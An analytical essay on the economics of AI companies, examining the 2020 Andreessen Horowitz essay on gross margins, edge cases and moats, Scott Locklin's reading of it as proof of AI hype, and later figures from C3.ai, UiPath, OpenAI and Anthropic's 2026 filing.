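# Scott Locklin and the a16z essay on the economics of AI startups

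## The a16z essay of 2020 and the evidence behind it

In *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* (2020), Martin Casado and Matt Bornstein of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued that startups selling artificial intelligence earned lower margins than software companies, needed more human labour and had weaker defences against competitors. Scott Locklin, who writes the blog Locklin on Science, took the essay as confirmation that commercial machine learning (building software by fitting a model to data) was overhyped. The dispute is over how much of that conclusion the essay can support.

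### Why investors care about gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue a company keeps after paying the direct costs of delivering its product. These costs, called cost of revenue, include computing, support staff and payments to suppliers. The company pays for research, sales and administration out of what is left. A company that takes in $100 and spends $30 on servers and support has a gross margin of 70%.

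In software as a service (SaaS), the seller runs the software and rents it to customers over the internet. Margins are high because the seller writes the program once and sells it many times. KBCM Technology Group, an investment-banking team, questioned executives at more than 350 companies for its *2021 Private SaaS Company Survey*. The median gross margin for 2020 was 80% on subscriptions and 73% on all revenue. A consulting firm, by contrast, needs separate staff for every project and can sell the work only once.

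Investors often price a young company as a multiple of its revenue, because its distant cash flows are too hard to forecast. In *All Revenue is Not Created Equal* (2011), published on Above the Crowd, the venture investor Bill Gurley warned against using the same multiple for every company. Gurley reasoned that owners eventually want cash, and revenue with large variable costs yields little of it. Subscriptions also renew, so investors can foresee next year's income, whereas consulting fees are typically one-off. And because people are a consulting firm's main input and main cost, it is hard to grow profit faster than sales. In 2011 Salesforce, a large SaaS company, traded at 7.5 times its expected 2012 revenue, while Amazon, with a 20% gross margin, traded at 1.5 times.

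A decade later, investors still valued software companies much more highly than services companies. eVal (2021), a valuation-data service, put median enterprise value (roughly, the price of a whole business, debt included) at 8.29 times revenue for packaged software in March 2021, and at 2.43 times for computer programming services. A dollar of software revenue was worth more than three times a dollar of services revenue, although software gross margins were less than twice as high. The rest of the premium has to come from things like renewals and growth. At those multiples, an AI startup would lose about 70% of its value if investors saw it as a services company instead of a software company, even if its sales stayed the same.

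### The three claims

Casado and Bornstein first reported that AI companies often had gross margins of 50-60%, compared with 60-80% or more for comparable SaaS companies and 30-50% for services businesses. AI companies often spent 25% or more of their revenue on cloud computing. A model needs retraining as the data it is used on drifts away from its training data, and inference (running the trained model to produce an output) takes more computation than reading a record from a database. Images, audio and video are also expensive to store and process.

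Labour was the other large cost. Many companies spent up to 10-15% of revenue on gathering and labelling training data. Some also kept people involved while the product ran, such as moderators who backed up a social network's filters, remote operators for self-driving vehicles, and doctors who combined their own judgment with a diagnostic device's output.

The rough income statement below is based on these figures. It assumes revenue of 100 for each kind of company and a margin in the middle of its range. In the AI column, the cloud and data lines follow the essay, and the 8 for live human work and customer support is the remainder.

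| | SaaS company | AI company | Services firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cloud computing | – | 25 | – |
| Gathering and labelling data | – | 12 | – |
| Human in the loop, customer support | – | 8 | – |
| Total cost of revenue | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Gross profit | 70 | 55 | 40 |

If both companies spend 35 on sales and marketing, the median that KBCM Technology Group found for 2020, the SaaS company has 35 left for engineers and administration, and the AI company has 20.

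Gross margin depends heavily on how the accountant classifies each cost. If the AI company books its data work as research, its gross margin rises from 55% to 67%, well inside the SaaS range, but its cash balance doesn't change. The cloud figure has the same problem because it covers training as well as inference. Casado and Bornstein told founders not to let variable costs "hide in R&D". A few months later, Casado, Wang and George (2020) cautioned in *Gross Margins, Early to Late*, a podcast from the same firm, that deciding what counts as a cost of delivery is harder than it sounds, particularly for companies using new technology.

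The second claim, about growth, was that a startup signs five or ten good customers, believes its product is ready, and then finds that each new deployment takes longer. Casado and Bornstein blamed the "long tail" of edge cases, the rare inputs that a model handles badly. For example, two carmakers checking parts for defects may need substantially different training data because their cameras are in different places on the assembly line. One founder described the "time cost" of AI. Her company starts every contract with a period of data collection and tuning, and generally cannot tell in advance how long it will last.

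As much as 40-50% of the intended functionality of the products a16z had examined could lie in the tail. That figure is a share of functions, but costs depend on the inputs a product handles. A chatbot might have to cover hundreds of rare requests that add up to a small part of its traffic. The tail would then be a nuisance to build for but fairly cheap to run.

The third claim was that AI companies had shallow moats, a moat being a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking customers or profits. Researchers published new model designs openly and anyone could download pre-trained versions, so a technical lead did not last. Data offered less protection than founders hoped, because it often belonged to customers or was already public. Casado and Lauten had made this case about data a year earlier in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019), citing a study of a customer-support chatbot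 by Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs. The first 20% of the data-gathering effort covered about 20% of what customers asked. Coverage then levelled off near 40%, since customers asked many of the remaining questions only once. Past that point, more data cost money without increasing coverage, and competitors could catch up.

A long tail can also protect the first company in a market. Andrew Ng, who leads the venture studio AI Fund, gave the example of web search in *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*. Rare queries make up a large fraction of all searches, and results keep improving as the search engine records more clicks, so a small rival with little data stays behind. Casado and Lauten conceded a similar point, writing that working through a complex market leaves "scar tissue that is itself defensible". The value of a data moat therefore depends on how soon the returns to data flatten out, which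 differs between tasks and can't be settled for the whole industry by one chatbot study.

The moat claim mattered more if the margin claim was right. George and Immerman (2020) pointed out in *Moats Before (Gross) Margins* that companies with modest gross margins can be extremely valuable (Apple's was 38%), but that a company without high margins will often need two or more moats to become that valuable.

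### Why better models might not raise margins

Casado and Bornstein expected better models to reduce the need for people, but they doubted that margins would improve much as a result. Every input has to go to either a person or a model, and so, they wrote of the two costs, "Reducing one tends to drive an increase in the other." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose customers pay $300 in total for 1,000 inputs, and having a person handle an input costs $0.50.

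| | Inputs handled by people | Inputs handled by the model | Model cost per input | Total cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 | 800 | $0.05 | $140 | 53% |
| Better model, higher price | 50 | 950 | $0.12 | $139 | 54% |
| Better model, old price | 50 | 950 | $0.05 | $72.50 | 76% |

With the more expensive model, the company cuts its human work by three quarters but saves only one dollar. Handing 150 more inputs to the model saves $75 of labour, and the company was already paying $40 for the old model, so it breaks even if it spends $115 on the 950 inputs. That is just over $0.12 each, about 2.4 times the old price. The argument holds if the better model costs at least that much per input. If it costs the same as the old one, total cost falls by almost half and the gross margin reaches a level typical of SaaS.

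In 2020 there was reason to expect models to be expensive. Casado and Bornstein wrote that in many fields, small gains in accuracy required exponentially more processing and data. The computing needed to train the most advanced models had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, while the number of transistors on Nvidia's graphics chips had grown about fourfold. In extreme cases, startups had found manual processing cheaper than a trained model. In the example, that would mean a model price above $0.50.

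The 300,000-fold figure is weaker support than it looks, because it describes the training of record-setting models. The argument about linked costs depends on the price per input of a model good enough for the customer's task. That price can fall even as record-setting models become more expensive to train, if chips improve, engineers learn to compress models, or customers won't pay for accuracy beyond a certain level (in data entry, say). Casado and Bornstein mentioned specialised chips and compression, but thought such advances would reduce costs "by some constant" and leave them well above the near-zero level of SaaS.

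Even cheap models would not guarantee good margins. The 76% in the table assumes that customers keep paying $300. If rivals can use the same model and competition pushes the price down to $155, the gross margin falls back to 53%. A startup keeps the saving only if it has a moat, so the essay's first claim depends on its third more than the essay makes explicit.

### How good the evidence was

A note at the foot of the essay gives the sources of the margin figures. For SaaS, the authors used a selection of listed companies, and for services firms they used annual reports filed with the US regulator. For AI companies, they relied on "several interviews with founders of AI startups". They called the pattern anecdotal, and outsiders could not check it because the essay did not name the startups, say how many there were or show how widely their margins varied. The AI and SaaS ranges also meet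 at 60%, so a good AI company could have the same margin as a mediocre SaaS company.

Comparing startups with listed companies is also difficult because some of the shortfall that the founders reported may have come from their companies being young. Two months before the essay, Casado (2019), in *Is There an Enterprise Margin Crisis?*, wrote that software startups with gross margins of 30-40% were not uncommon, and listed nine causes. One was expensive AI, but others had little to do with AI, such as wasteful use of cloud services by companies in a hurry to grow, and early reliance on services work to win customers.

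The KBCM Technology Group survey is a fairer comparison because it covers private companies, half of them with annual recurring revenue below $8.5 million. Its median of 73% is still 13 to 23 points higher than the figures for AI companies. The gap was therefore probably real, although the median excludes companies with less than $5 million in recurring revenue, the ones most like an early AI startup.

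The authors called themselves "huge believers" in AI, and a16z had money in AI companies, so they had little to gain by criticizing the sector. But a firm that buys shares in startups is not harmed when founders learn to expect lower valuations.

Much of the essay is advice for those founders. The most revealing recommendation was to train one model and share it among all customers. Casado and Bornstein had seen a "massive difference" in cost of revenue between startups that did this and startups that trained a separate model for each customer, so part of the margin problem comes from product design. They also recommended choosing narrow problems with high volume and low complexity, such as transcription, and planning for high variable costs from the start. Where customers wanted services, they told founders to embrace them, for example by selling finished translations instead of translation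 software. Founders who did so would knowingly accept a lower margin in return for a larger market.

### Replies and follow-up in 2020

Determined AI, which built infrastructure for machine learning, replied the following month with *What Andreessen Horowitz Got Wrong About AI*, first published in Forbes. The company agreed that the essay described AI businesses accurately at the time and disputed only that the description would remain accurate. It compared AI in 2020 with the early years of SaaS, when Salesforce also needed heavy upfront investment, until virtualisation and cloud computing made infrastructure cheaper. It predicted that competition would likewise end Nvidia's monopoly pricing on graphics chips and that better tools would solve the remaining problems, all within the five to seven years that a venture investor waits for a return.

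Determined AI had an obvious interest in arguing that better tools would solve the problem. Its argument is reasonable for computing costs but weak for edge cases. The reply attributed the difficulty with edge cases to immature technology, but didn't explain how cheaper infrastructure would help a model handle inputs unlike those in its training data.

In August, Casado and Bornstein (2020) published a follow-up on edge cases, *Taming the Tail*. It drew on conversations with dozens of machine-learning teams, more than the several interviews behind the February figures, but it contained advice and examples, not new margin data. Casado and Bornstein now treated the long tail of edge cases as a major cause of the poor economics. They reported, again from anecdote, that a developer may at some point need ten times the data for a result that seems twice as good, and that development costs and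 failure rates could be three to five times those of ordinary software.

The follow-up was more useful in explaining why some AI companies did better than others. The engineers advised avoiding machine learning altogether when a problem had no long tail. If the tail looked much the same for every customer, one set of models could serve them all. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wanted to detect automated visitors to millions of websites but made no progress when it treated "bots" as a single category. Its engineers sorted them into six or seven types and trained a model for each. Casado and Bornstein described the resulting system's gross margins as software-like.

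The problem was hard when the tail changed from one customer to the next. Companies that analysed factory floors often ended up with a separate model for each customer or even each assembly line. Some companies found partial remedies. A marketing startup merged thousands of customer-specific models into one that was much cheaper to retrain, and a chief executive saved about $10 million a year by moving from Amazon's cloud to the company's own machines. These cases suggest that margins depended at least as much on the problem a startup picked as on its use of machine learning, which an average of 50-60% does not show. Casado and Bornstein still thought it unlikely that AI economics would "ever quite match traditional software".

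They also discussed large pre-trained language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, new that year, which could have undermined the whole analysis by letting a startup adapt one general model to each customer with only a little data. Few companies were using these models heavily, partly because models of that size were difficult and costly to run. In December, a16z's year-end review, *AI in 2020* (2020), credited GPT-3 with letting its users avoid some of the cost of training data, but still listed as an open question whether AI businesses would come to resemble software businesses as the market matured. The title of a later a16z piece, *Questioning Margins is a Boring Cliche*, suggests that the firm grew impatient with the subject.

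## What Scott Locklin made of the essay

### The blogger and the post

Scott Locklin trained as a physicist and later worked with data for businesses. In *Conditional probability*, Locklin (2026) wrote that physics courses had barely covered the subject, and that he came to need it when estimating how many views an advertisement would get. In a December 2025 post, he wrote that he took time off from graduate school to do technology consulting and afterwards found an academic career unappealing.

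Locklin's blog covers physics, health, history and books, and it often attacks fields whose practitioners he thinks have fooled themselves or the public. He published *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit* in 2019, a year before the AI post. He still called quantum computers "obviously fake" in January 2026, although the theorist Aaronson, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, has urged a prompt move to encryption that can withstand them. On Substack, Locklin (2025) denied that exercise science, computer science and economics were sciences, and collected examples of "group madness in technology". He would probably have been hard on AI startups whatever their margins were, so his low opinion of them is not much evidence in itself, and his use of a16z's evidence is more interesting.

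Locklin responded later in February 2020 with a post called *Andreessen-Horowitz craps on "AI" startups from a great height*. He put "AI" in quotation marks because he prefers the term "machine learning". In the opening of the post, he called the essay "absolutely brutal" and took it as confirmation that commercial machine learning was overhyped.

### How the verdict differs from the essay

A reader could find signs of hype in the essay without distorting it. Something is overhyped if people expect more of it than it delivers, and Casado and Bornstein reported several disappointed expectations. Some users assumed that an AI product had human or even superhuman abilities. Many companies were finding that the smallest task worth automating was narrower than they had expected. Others had planned to sell only software and were now hiring people to provide services as well. Casado and Bornstein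 also warned that private investors' money "can hide these inefficiencies in the short term", especially when investors push for growth over profit.

The authors, however, wrote near the end of the essay that the pattern "may be good news". They reasoned that markets, not individual companies, determine things like variable costs and moats, so unfamiliar financial results suggested that AI companies were opening new markets. a16z's March 2020 newsletter, *AI = Software + Services; From product to sales CEO*, repeated the three problems and continued, "Even so, we remain optimistic about AI." It said that founders could reduce the problems or even turn them into strengths.

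Locklin's word "brutal" fits the essay's findings but not this conclusion. The authors were telling founders how to run such companies and intended to keep investing in them. But their optimism doesn't follow from their evidence, because an ordinary software company with a large enough cloud bill could also have a gross margin of 50-60% without being in a new market.

### Four meanings of "overhyped"

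The word can mean at least four things: that the technology does not work, that it works but suits a services business better than a software business, that its profits go to suppliers and established companies, or that investors pay too much for the startups. The essay's evidence bears on each claim differently.

Gross margin is weakest as evidence of whether the technology works. Suppose a product saves a customer $1,000 of labour, sells for $100 and costs $45 to deliver. The seller's gross margin is 55% and the customer is $900 better off. If a rival forces the price down to $60, the margin drops to 25% and the customer's gain rises to $940, though the product does the same work. A useless product can also have an excellent margin until customers decline to renew. Renewal rates or measurements of the labour saved would have been better evidence, but the essay has neither.

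Locklin's 2026 post is about conditional probability, which can be used to work out how much low margins should change a reader's view of whether AI products work. In one of his examples, the chance of drawing an ace is 4 in 52 from a full deck and 4 in 42 after ten other cards have been removed. A reader might think at first that AI products are equally likely to work or not. The reader might also expect low margins in 80% of cases if the products don't work, and in 60% of cases if they do, because suppliers and rivals may take the profit. Learning that margins are low should then raise the reader's probability that the products don't work from 50% to about 57%. These percentages are invented, but the change will be small whenever useful products often have low margins too. Consulting firms, for example, have lower margins than AI startups, but people don't conclude from this that consulting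 never works.

The essay's material on edge cases is better evidence of a technical shortfall. A model that fails only on rare inputs still works, but in fewer cases than a buyer may have hoped. Determined AI sold AI infrastructure and disagreed with the essay about the future, but it conceded that investing in AI did not yet make sense for every business, and wrote of "the golden age of AI, but the dark ages of infrastructure". This evidence gives some support to the claim that sellers promised too much, but none to the claim that the products were worthless.

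The claim about services has the best support, and Casado and Bornstein made it themselves. They wrote that "you can replace the services firm, but you can't (completely) replace the services", and their reports of labelling, monitoring and customer-specific tuning support it. The pattern apparently continued after the technology changed. In *O Moat, Where Art Thou?*, written after startups had begun to sell AI agents to companies, Haldar observed that nearly all of these startups want to be pure product companies but end up as builders of custom solutions, "aka consultants". They call their consultants "forward deployed engineers" because nobody likes the word "consultants". But Haldar also pointed out that Palantir, a data-analysis company, looked like a consultancy for a decade before people noticed that it had a durable product, so a startup that does a lot of custom work may remain a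 services firm or may be learning what product to build.

The essay gives some evidence about who keeps the profit, because it shows where some of the revenue goes. In the rough income statement used earlier, a startup with revenue of 100 paid 25 to cloud providers and had 20 left after delivery costs and sales. If we assume that its engineers and administration cost 30, and that the cloud providers keep 30% of what they are paid as profit, the startup loses 10 and the providers make 7.50. So a startup could lose money while its suppliers made a profit, even if its technology worked well. But the essay contains no figures on the suppliers' costs, so it can't show that this was typical.

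The evidence about established companies comes mostly from other writers. A few months before the essay, the technology analyst Evans (2019) wrote in *The deployment phase of machine learning* that existing companies and products were absorbing machine learning, "often invisibly". Evans also described new companies that used it to solve one complete problem. Descript, for example, sold radio producers a tool for editing recorded speech and did not need to sell them "AI". The commentator mohsseha, who accepted the essay's basic premise, argued in *AI & Traditional SAAS Businesses* that the largest technology firms had a natural advantage, because only a few companies could reach the best performance in fields such as vision. Designing a single recent image model had probably cost at least $1 million in cloud computing.

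That argument conflicts with the essay's point about pre-trained models, since a startup that can download a model doesn't have to pay to design it. Large firms would then have to rely on other advantages, such as their data and existing customers. Casado and Bornstein came close to the same conclusion when they wrote that, for defending a business, AI may be "largely a pass-through" to the underlying product and data. On that view, profits go to whoever already has a good product and data that others lack, which would often be an established company.

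Bigabid's *The New Business of AI* answered the charge that machine learning startups have no moat or "special sauce" by pointing to the advertising company's data on audiences and to clients who trusted it with their customer records. The company conceded that in some fields standard models come close to the best available performance. Its defence is plausible but depends partly on records that belong to its clients, who could presumably share them with a competitor too.

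Whether investors overpaid depends on prices, which the essay doesn't give. According to the essay, though, many investors were betting that AI businesses would resemble software businesses, and the cost of that bet can be roughly estimated. If investors pay the same for each dollar of gross profit, and a software company with a 70% margin is worth 8.29 times its revenue (the median that eVal reported for packaged software in 2021), then an AI company with a 55% margin should be worth about 6.5 times its revenue. An investor who paid the full software price would have overpaid by roughly a quarter. That mistake is real but modest, and an AI company would make up for it if its revenue grew 27% larger than the software company's. A much larger loss, like the 70% that comes from valuing the startup as a services company, would also require poor growth and weak renewals.

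### The case for Locklin's reading

Locklin can point out that the bad news came from investors in AI companies. Although a16z has an interest in lower valuations, its admission is more credible than the same statement from a habitual sceptic.

Some people who worked in the field also recognized the description. ikding, in *New business of AI a16z*, called the essay superbly written and recalled a discussion with a former manager at the bank Capital One covering many of the same points. Versace, in *Understanding AI startups*, praised a similar account, in which startups pay large sums to Amazon and other cloud providers because they have to train their models repeatedly. Versace had first programmed a neural network 25 years earlier and thought the mathematics had hardly changed since.

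These endorsements are a small sample, and people who agree with an article are more likely to post notes on it. The Capital One conversation is the most useful because the manager seems to have reached the same view independently. The endorsements also support a narrower conclusion than Locklin's. The practitioners agreed about costs and business models, and ikding recommended the essay to machine-learning professionals choosing their next job, which suggests that ikding didn't think the field was hollow.

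### Whether low margins last

The main objection to Locklin's inference is that a margin describes a company at one moment and can change. a16z later argued, in a piece on margins as a "boring cliche", that critics had made the same complaint in every period of computing, first about Amazon and Netflix, then about Uber and DoorDash, and later about AI models and the applications built on them. It considered such criticism often wrong and at best short-sighted. The investment firm Notable Capital named Snowflake, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Vercel as software companies that reached the usual SaaS margins only after growing large.

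Both firms invest in startups, and both chose their examples from companies that survived, so the examples don't show how many other low-margin companies failed. They do prove that a company can have low early margins and still be a good business, which is enough to refute any claim that margins in 2020 determined whether AI startups could be good businesses.

Whether growth improves a startup's gross margin depends on which costs grow with sales. A startup with $1 million in revenue might pay $400,000 for servers regardless of sales, plus 20 cents in other costs for each dollar it sells. Its gross margin is 40%. At $10 million in revenue, the servers still cost $400,000, and the margin is 76%. A second startup might have no fixed costs but spend 45 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and human work. Its margin starts higher, at 55%, but growth alone won't improve it.

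Casado and Bornstein thought AI startups were more like the second company. The slow work of deploying a product for each new customer fades as an ordinary software company matures, but they wrote that for AI companies it "doesn't necessarily disappear over time". They also doubted that any amount of work on products or sales could completely solve the margin problem. So Snowflake and Cloudflare are a good reply to Locklin only if AI startups' costs follow the same pattern, or if computing gets so cheap that the difference doesn't matter.

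Locklin had linked AI's capability to the economics of AI startups, but Casado and Bornstein's own firm later separated the two issues. a16z's *The economic case for generative AI and foundation models* has a section headed "Capability != economics" ("!=" means "does not equal"). It explains that the historical trouble with AI was not "that it doesn't work" but that startups built purely around AI had struggled to become attractive businesses. The firm was making a case for a new generation of AI companies, so it had a reason to blame the old business models. But the distinction is sound, and it matches what the 2020 essay measured.

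### Locklin's later view

Locklin was still critical of AI hype in December 2025, when he reviewed *Invention and Innovation*, Vaclav Smil's 2023 book on the history of failed and disappointing technologies. He approved of Smil's "disapproving sounds at the AI hypewagon". He wrote that new technology had mostly stopped making great changes to how people live decades earlier, and that people now got Twitter and phones that could call a taxi, where earlier generations had got refrigeration and gas turbines.

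The complaint is broader than the one in 2020. Locklin now judged AI by how much it changes ordinary life, and the review does not mention startups' margins. Whether a technology passes that test does not determine whether the companies that sell it make money.

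## What company accounts have shown about margins since 2020

### Companies of the 2020 generation

Two companies from the essay's era, C3.ai and UiPath, went public soon after it appeared and had to publish audited accounts. C3.ai sells machine-learning software for jobs such as predicting when industrial equipment will fail. UiPath sells software "robots" that carry out repetitive office tasks. Both count hosting, customer support and installation staff as cost of revenue.

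| Company and financial year | Revenue | Gross margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3.ai, to April 2021 | $183 million | 76% | $56 million |
| C3.ai, to April 2025 | $389 million | 61% | $289 million |
| UiPath, to January 2021 | $608 million | 89% | $92 million |
| UiPath, to January 2025 | $1,430 million | 83% | $74 million |

UiPath and C3.ai both began with gross margins well above the essay's 50-60%. UiPath is a poor test of the essay, because its robots mostly followed rules that people had written, and many customers ran them on their own machines and so paid for the computing themselves. C3.ai is a better test, and its gross margin fell by 15 points in four years. The company blamed trial projects, which cost more to deliver than ordinary subscriptions. In the quarter to July 2025, its revenue fell 19% from a year earlier and its gross margin dropped to 38%. But even a software-like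 gross margin of 76% had not made C3.ai a good business, because it was still losing 30 cents on each dollar of revenue.

Companies that go public are also a favourable sample. Element AI, a Montreal startup that built custom AI systems for large companies, raised about $257 million and sold itself to ServiceNow for roughly $230 million a few months after the essay was published. Olive AI, which automated hospital paperwork, was valued at $4 billion in 2021 and closed in 2023. Neither published a gross margin, but an average that included such companies would probably be lower than the margins in the table.

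### OpenAI and the cost of training

By 2026, most of the industry's revenue and losses were in a different kind of company: AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products rely on. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 were leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, whose article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) described figures that the Financial Times had independently verified. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, as TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) also reported.

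The leaked figures allow a rough estimate of gross margin. OpenAI rents much of its computing from Microsoft. According to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the accounts, $6.05 billion of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft counted as cost of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's total cost of revenue at about 81%, so the total was about $7.5 billion.

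| OpenAI, 2025 | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue (estimate) | 7.5 | 57% |
| Gross profit (estimate) | 5.6 | 43% |
| Research and development | 19.2 | 147% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.7 | 44% |
| Other costs (remainder) | 1.6 | 12% |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | 160% |

Reports give the same operating loss for OpenAI but different net losses, either $38.5 billion or $60.4 billion. The net loss includes very large non-cash charges from the company's change of legal structure.

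AI labs usually book training as research, so OpenAI could keep 43 cents of each dollar of revenue after delivery costs and still lose $1.60. That accounting makes sense because a lab trains a model before it has anything to deliver, and the training bill doesn't grow when a customer sends another query. But if the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft under research and development had counted as cost of revenue, OpenAI's gross margin would have been about minus 38%.

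Whether training is an investment depends on how long a model keeps bringing in revenue. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to train a model, which brings in $2 billion the next year and costs $0.8 billion to run. The gross margin is 60%, and the model has earned $200 million more than it cost to train and run. If the lab spends $5 billion on a successor in that same year, it reports a loss of $3.8 billion. That is a reasonable bet if the successor earns proportionately more. But if customers switch to whichever lab has the newest model, the lab has to keep training new ones to hold on to its revenue, which makes training a cost of staying in business, like the servers.

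### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic gave a more detailed picture in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the annual accounts in the filing are audited but the 2026 figures are not.

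Revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion two years later. Between January and September 2026 it reached $33.2 billion. The table uses quarterly figures from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* and Rijo's article, with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

| Anthropic, 2026, $ billion | January-March | April-June | July-September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
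| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Share of revenue left after computing | 28% | 52% | 42% |
| Operating profit or loss | -1.7 | 1.0 | -0.6 |

The 52% and 42% measure something different from the margins in the 2020 essay, though they look similar. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, noted that the computing figures include training, and Sacra warned that the ratio of revenue to computing "does not establish a gross margin". A gross margin calculation would leave out training and include other delivery costs, such as support staff.

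Outside estimates vary widely. Before the public filing, the data company PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter. That now looks too low, because Anthropic kept 52% of its revenue that quarter even after paying for training. A 44% margin would require other delivery costs of at least $900 million plus the full amount it spent on training. The 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must leave out much of the computing bill, which was at least 48% of revenue in each of the three quarters. The labs also have trouble predicting their margins. Both had fallen short of their own forecasts, according to Muppidi, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*.

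Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, argued that investors need to know how many tokens Anthropic processes and the revenue and cost per token. Tokens are small pieces of text, and labs bill most usage by the token. Oil producers already have to report the average price and production cost of a barrel. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the filing does not show what Anthropic pays each of them.

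The headline net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is much less informative. About $94 billion of it was a paper loss on notes that will convert into shares, which Anthropic had to revalue as its own valuation rose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent on operations in the first half of the year. That is too generous for the whole period, since Anthropic made an operating loss in two of the three quarters. But $2 billion of the third-quarter costs was a non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, and without it the quarter would have been profitable.

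The more important cause of the third-quarter loss was the price of computing. Anthropic bought $5 billion of it under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. If that capacity had been a third cheaper, the share of revenue left after computing would have returned to 52%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contract discounts also reduced revenue by $600 million between the second and third quarters. Usage grew enough to outweigh them.

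Anthropic has responded to the high price of short-term computing by committing years ahead. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, some running to 2045. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, so the payments would take up all its revenue if revenue stopped growing. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that 70% of the combined value of seven large computing deals was non-cancellable, while Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time.

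Casado and Bornstein worried about costs that rise with every sale. Much of Anthropic's computing bill is instead fixed in advance, so its margins improve quickly when demand beats the forecast and collapse when demand falls short. Strauss and O'Reilly compared the company to an airline that has leased its planes and must fill the seats. They also noted that Anthropic is moving from buying cloud services to leasing equipment, including $161 billion of leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accounting rules spread the cost of such leases over time, so future margins won't be strictly comparable with those in the table.

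Investors did not apply the discount that the essay's logic implied. Anthropic's May 2026 financing round valued the company at $965 billion, about 20 times the $47 billion of annualised revenue that PitchBook reported. Packaged software companies had traded at about 8 times revenue in 2021. In November, Anthropic's public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). These prices reflect the growth that buyers expected, which may not materialise.

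### Application companies and the price of a task

Many companies that sell applications running on foundation models buy the models from a lab, so the lab's price, including any margin it earns, becomes part of their cost of revenue. Most of these application companies are private and publish no accounts. The venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners (2025) reported in *The State of AI 2025* that gross margins averaged about 25% among the fastest-growing AI startups it studied and about 60% in a group growing more steadily. The 60% average is at the top of the 2020 range, but the 25% average is below the margins of the services firms in the original essay.

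Flat-rate pricing explains part of the difference. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them use $5 worth of computing and five use $200 worth. Revenue is $2,000, costs are $1,475 and the gross margin is 26%. If the company caps the heavy users at $40 of computing each, the margin rises to 66%. If they cancel because of the cap, it rises to 75%. Sellers of ordinary software had seldom needed to worry about heavy use, because an enthusiastic customer costs little more to serve than an idle one.

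Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, changed its pricing in June 2025. Its $20 plan, which had included 500 fast requests a month, now included $20 of model use at the labs' prices. Some customers ran up unexpected charges, and the company apologised and offered refunds. The new plan limited the company's losses, but a subscriber who uses the full allowance still brings in no gross profit unless Anysphere gets a discount from the labs or sends some of the work to cheaper models.

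The labs have also moved towards usage-based pricing. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its self-service plan for large organisations costs $20 a month per seat, with usage billed separately.

Usage pricing matters more as products take on longer tasks, because the bill for a task can rise while the price per token falls. Sacra listed Anthropic's prices per million tokens as $10 for reading and $50 for writing on Fable 5.1, and $2 and $10 on the cheaper Sonnet 5.5. PitchBook (2026) explained that writing costs more because a model reads a prompt in one parallel pass but writes one token at a time. The two tasks below use these prices and invented token counts.

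| | One question to Fable 5.1 | Coding task by an agent using Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 40 |
| Tokens read | 2,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 40,000 |
| Cost | $0.045 | $2.80 |

The agent's task costs 62 times as much as the question, even though each token costs a fifth as much. An agent (a system that works through many steps by itself) calls the model again whenever it opens a file, edits code or runs a test, and each call may include much of the earlier work. Labs discount text that the model has already read, but even if reading were free, the agent's writing would cost 40 cents, about nine times the price of the question.

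A customer may be happy to pay $2.80 for work that would have taken a programmer an hour. A seller that adds a fixed percentage to the model's cost keeps its margin however long the task is, but one that charges a flat monthly fee loses margin as customers give its agents more to do, even if the labs keep cutting prices.

Application companies can also try to buy less from the labs. Anysphere built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. This gives Anysphere more control over the cost of each query, but it has to pay for further training and find somewhere to run the model.

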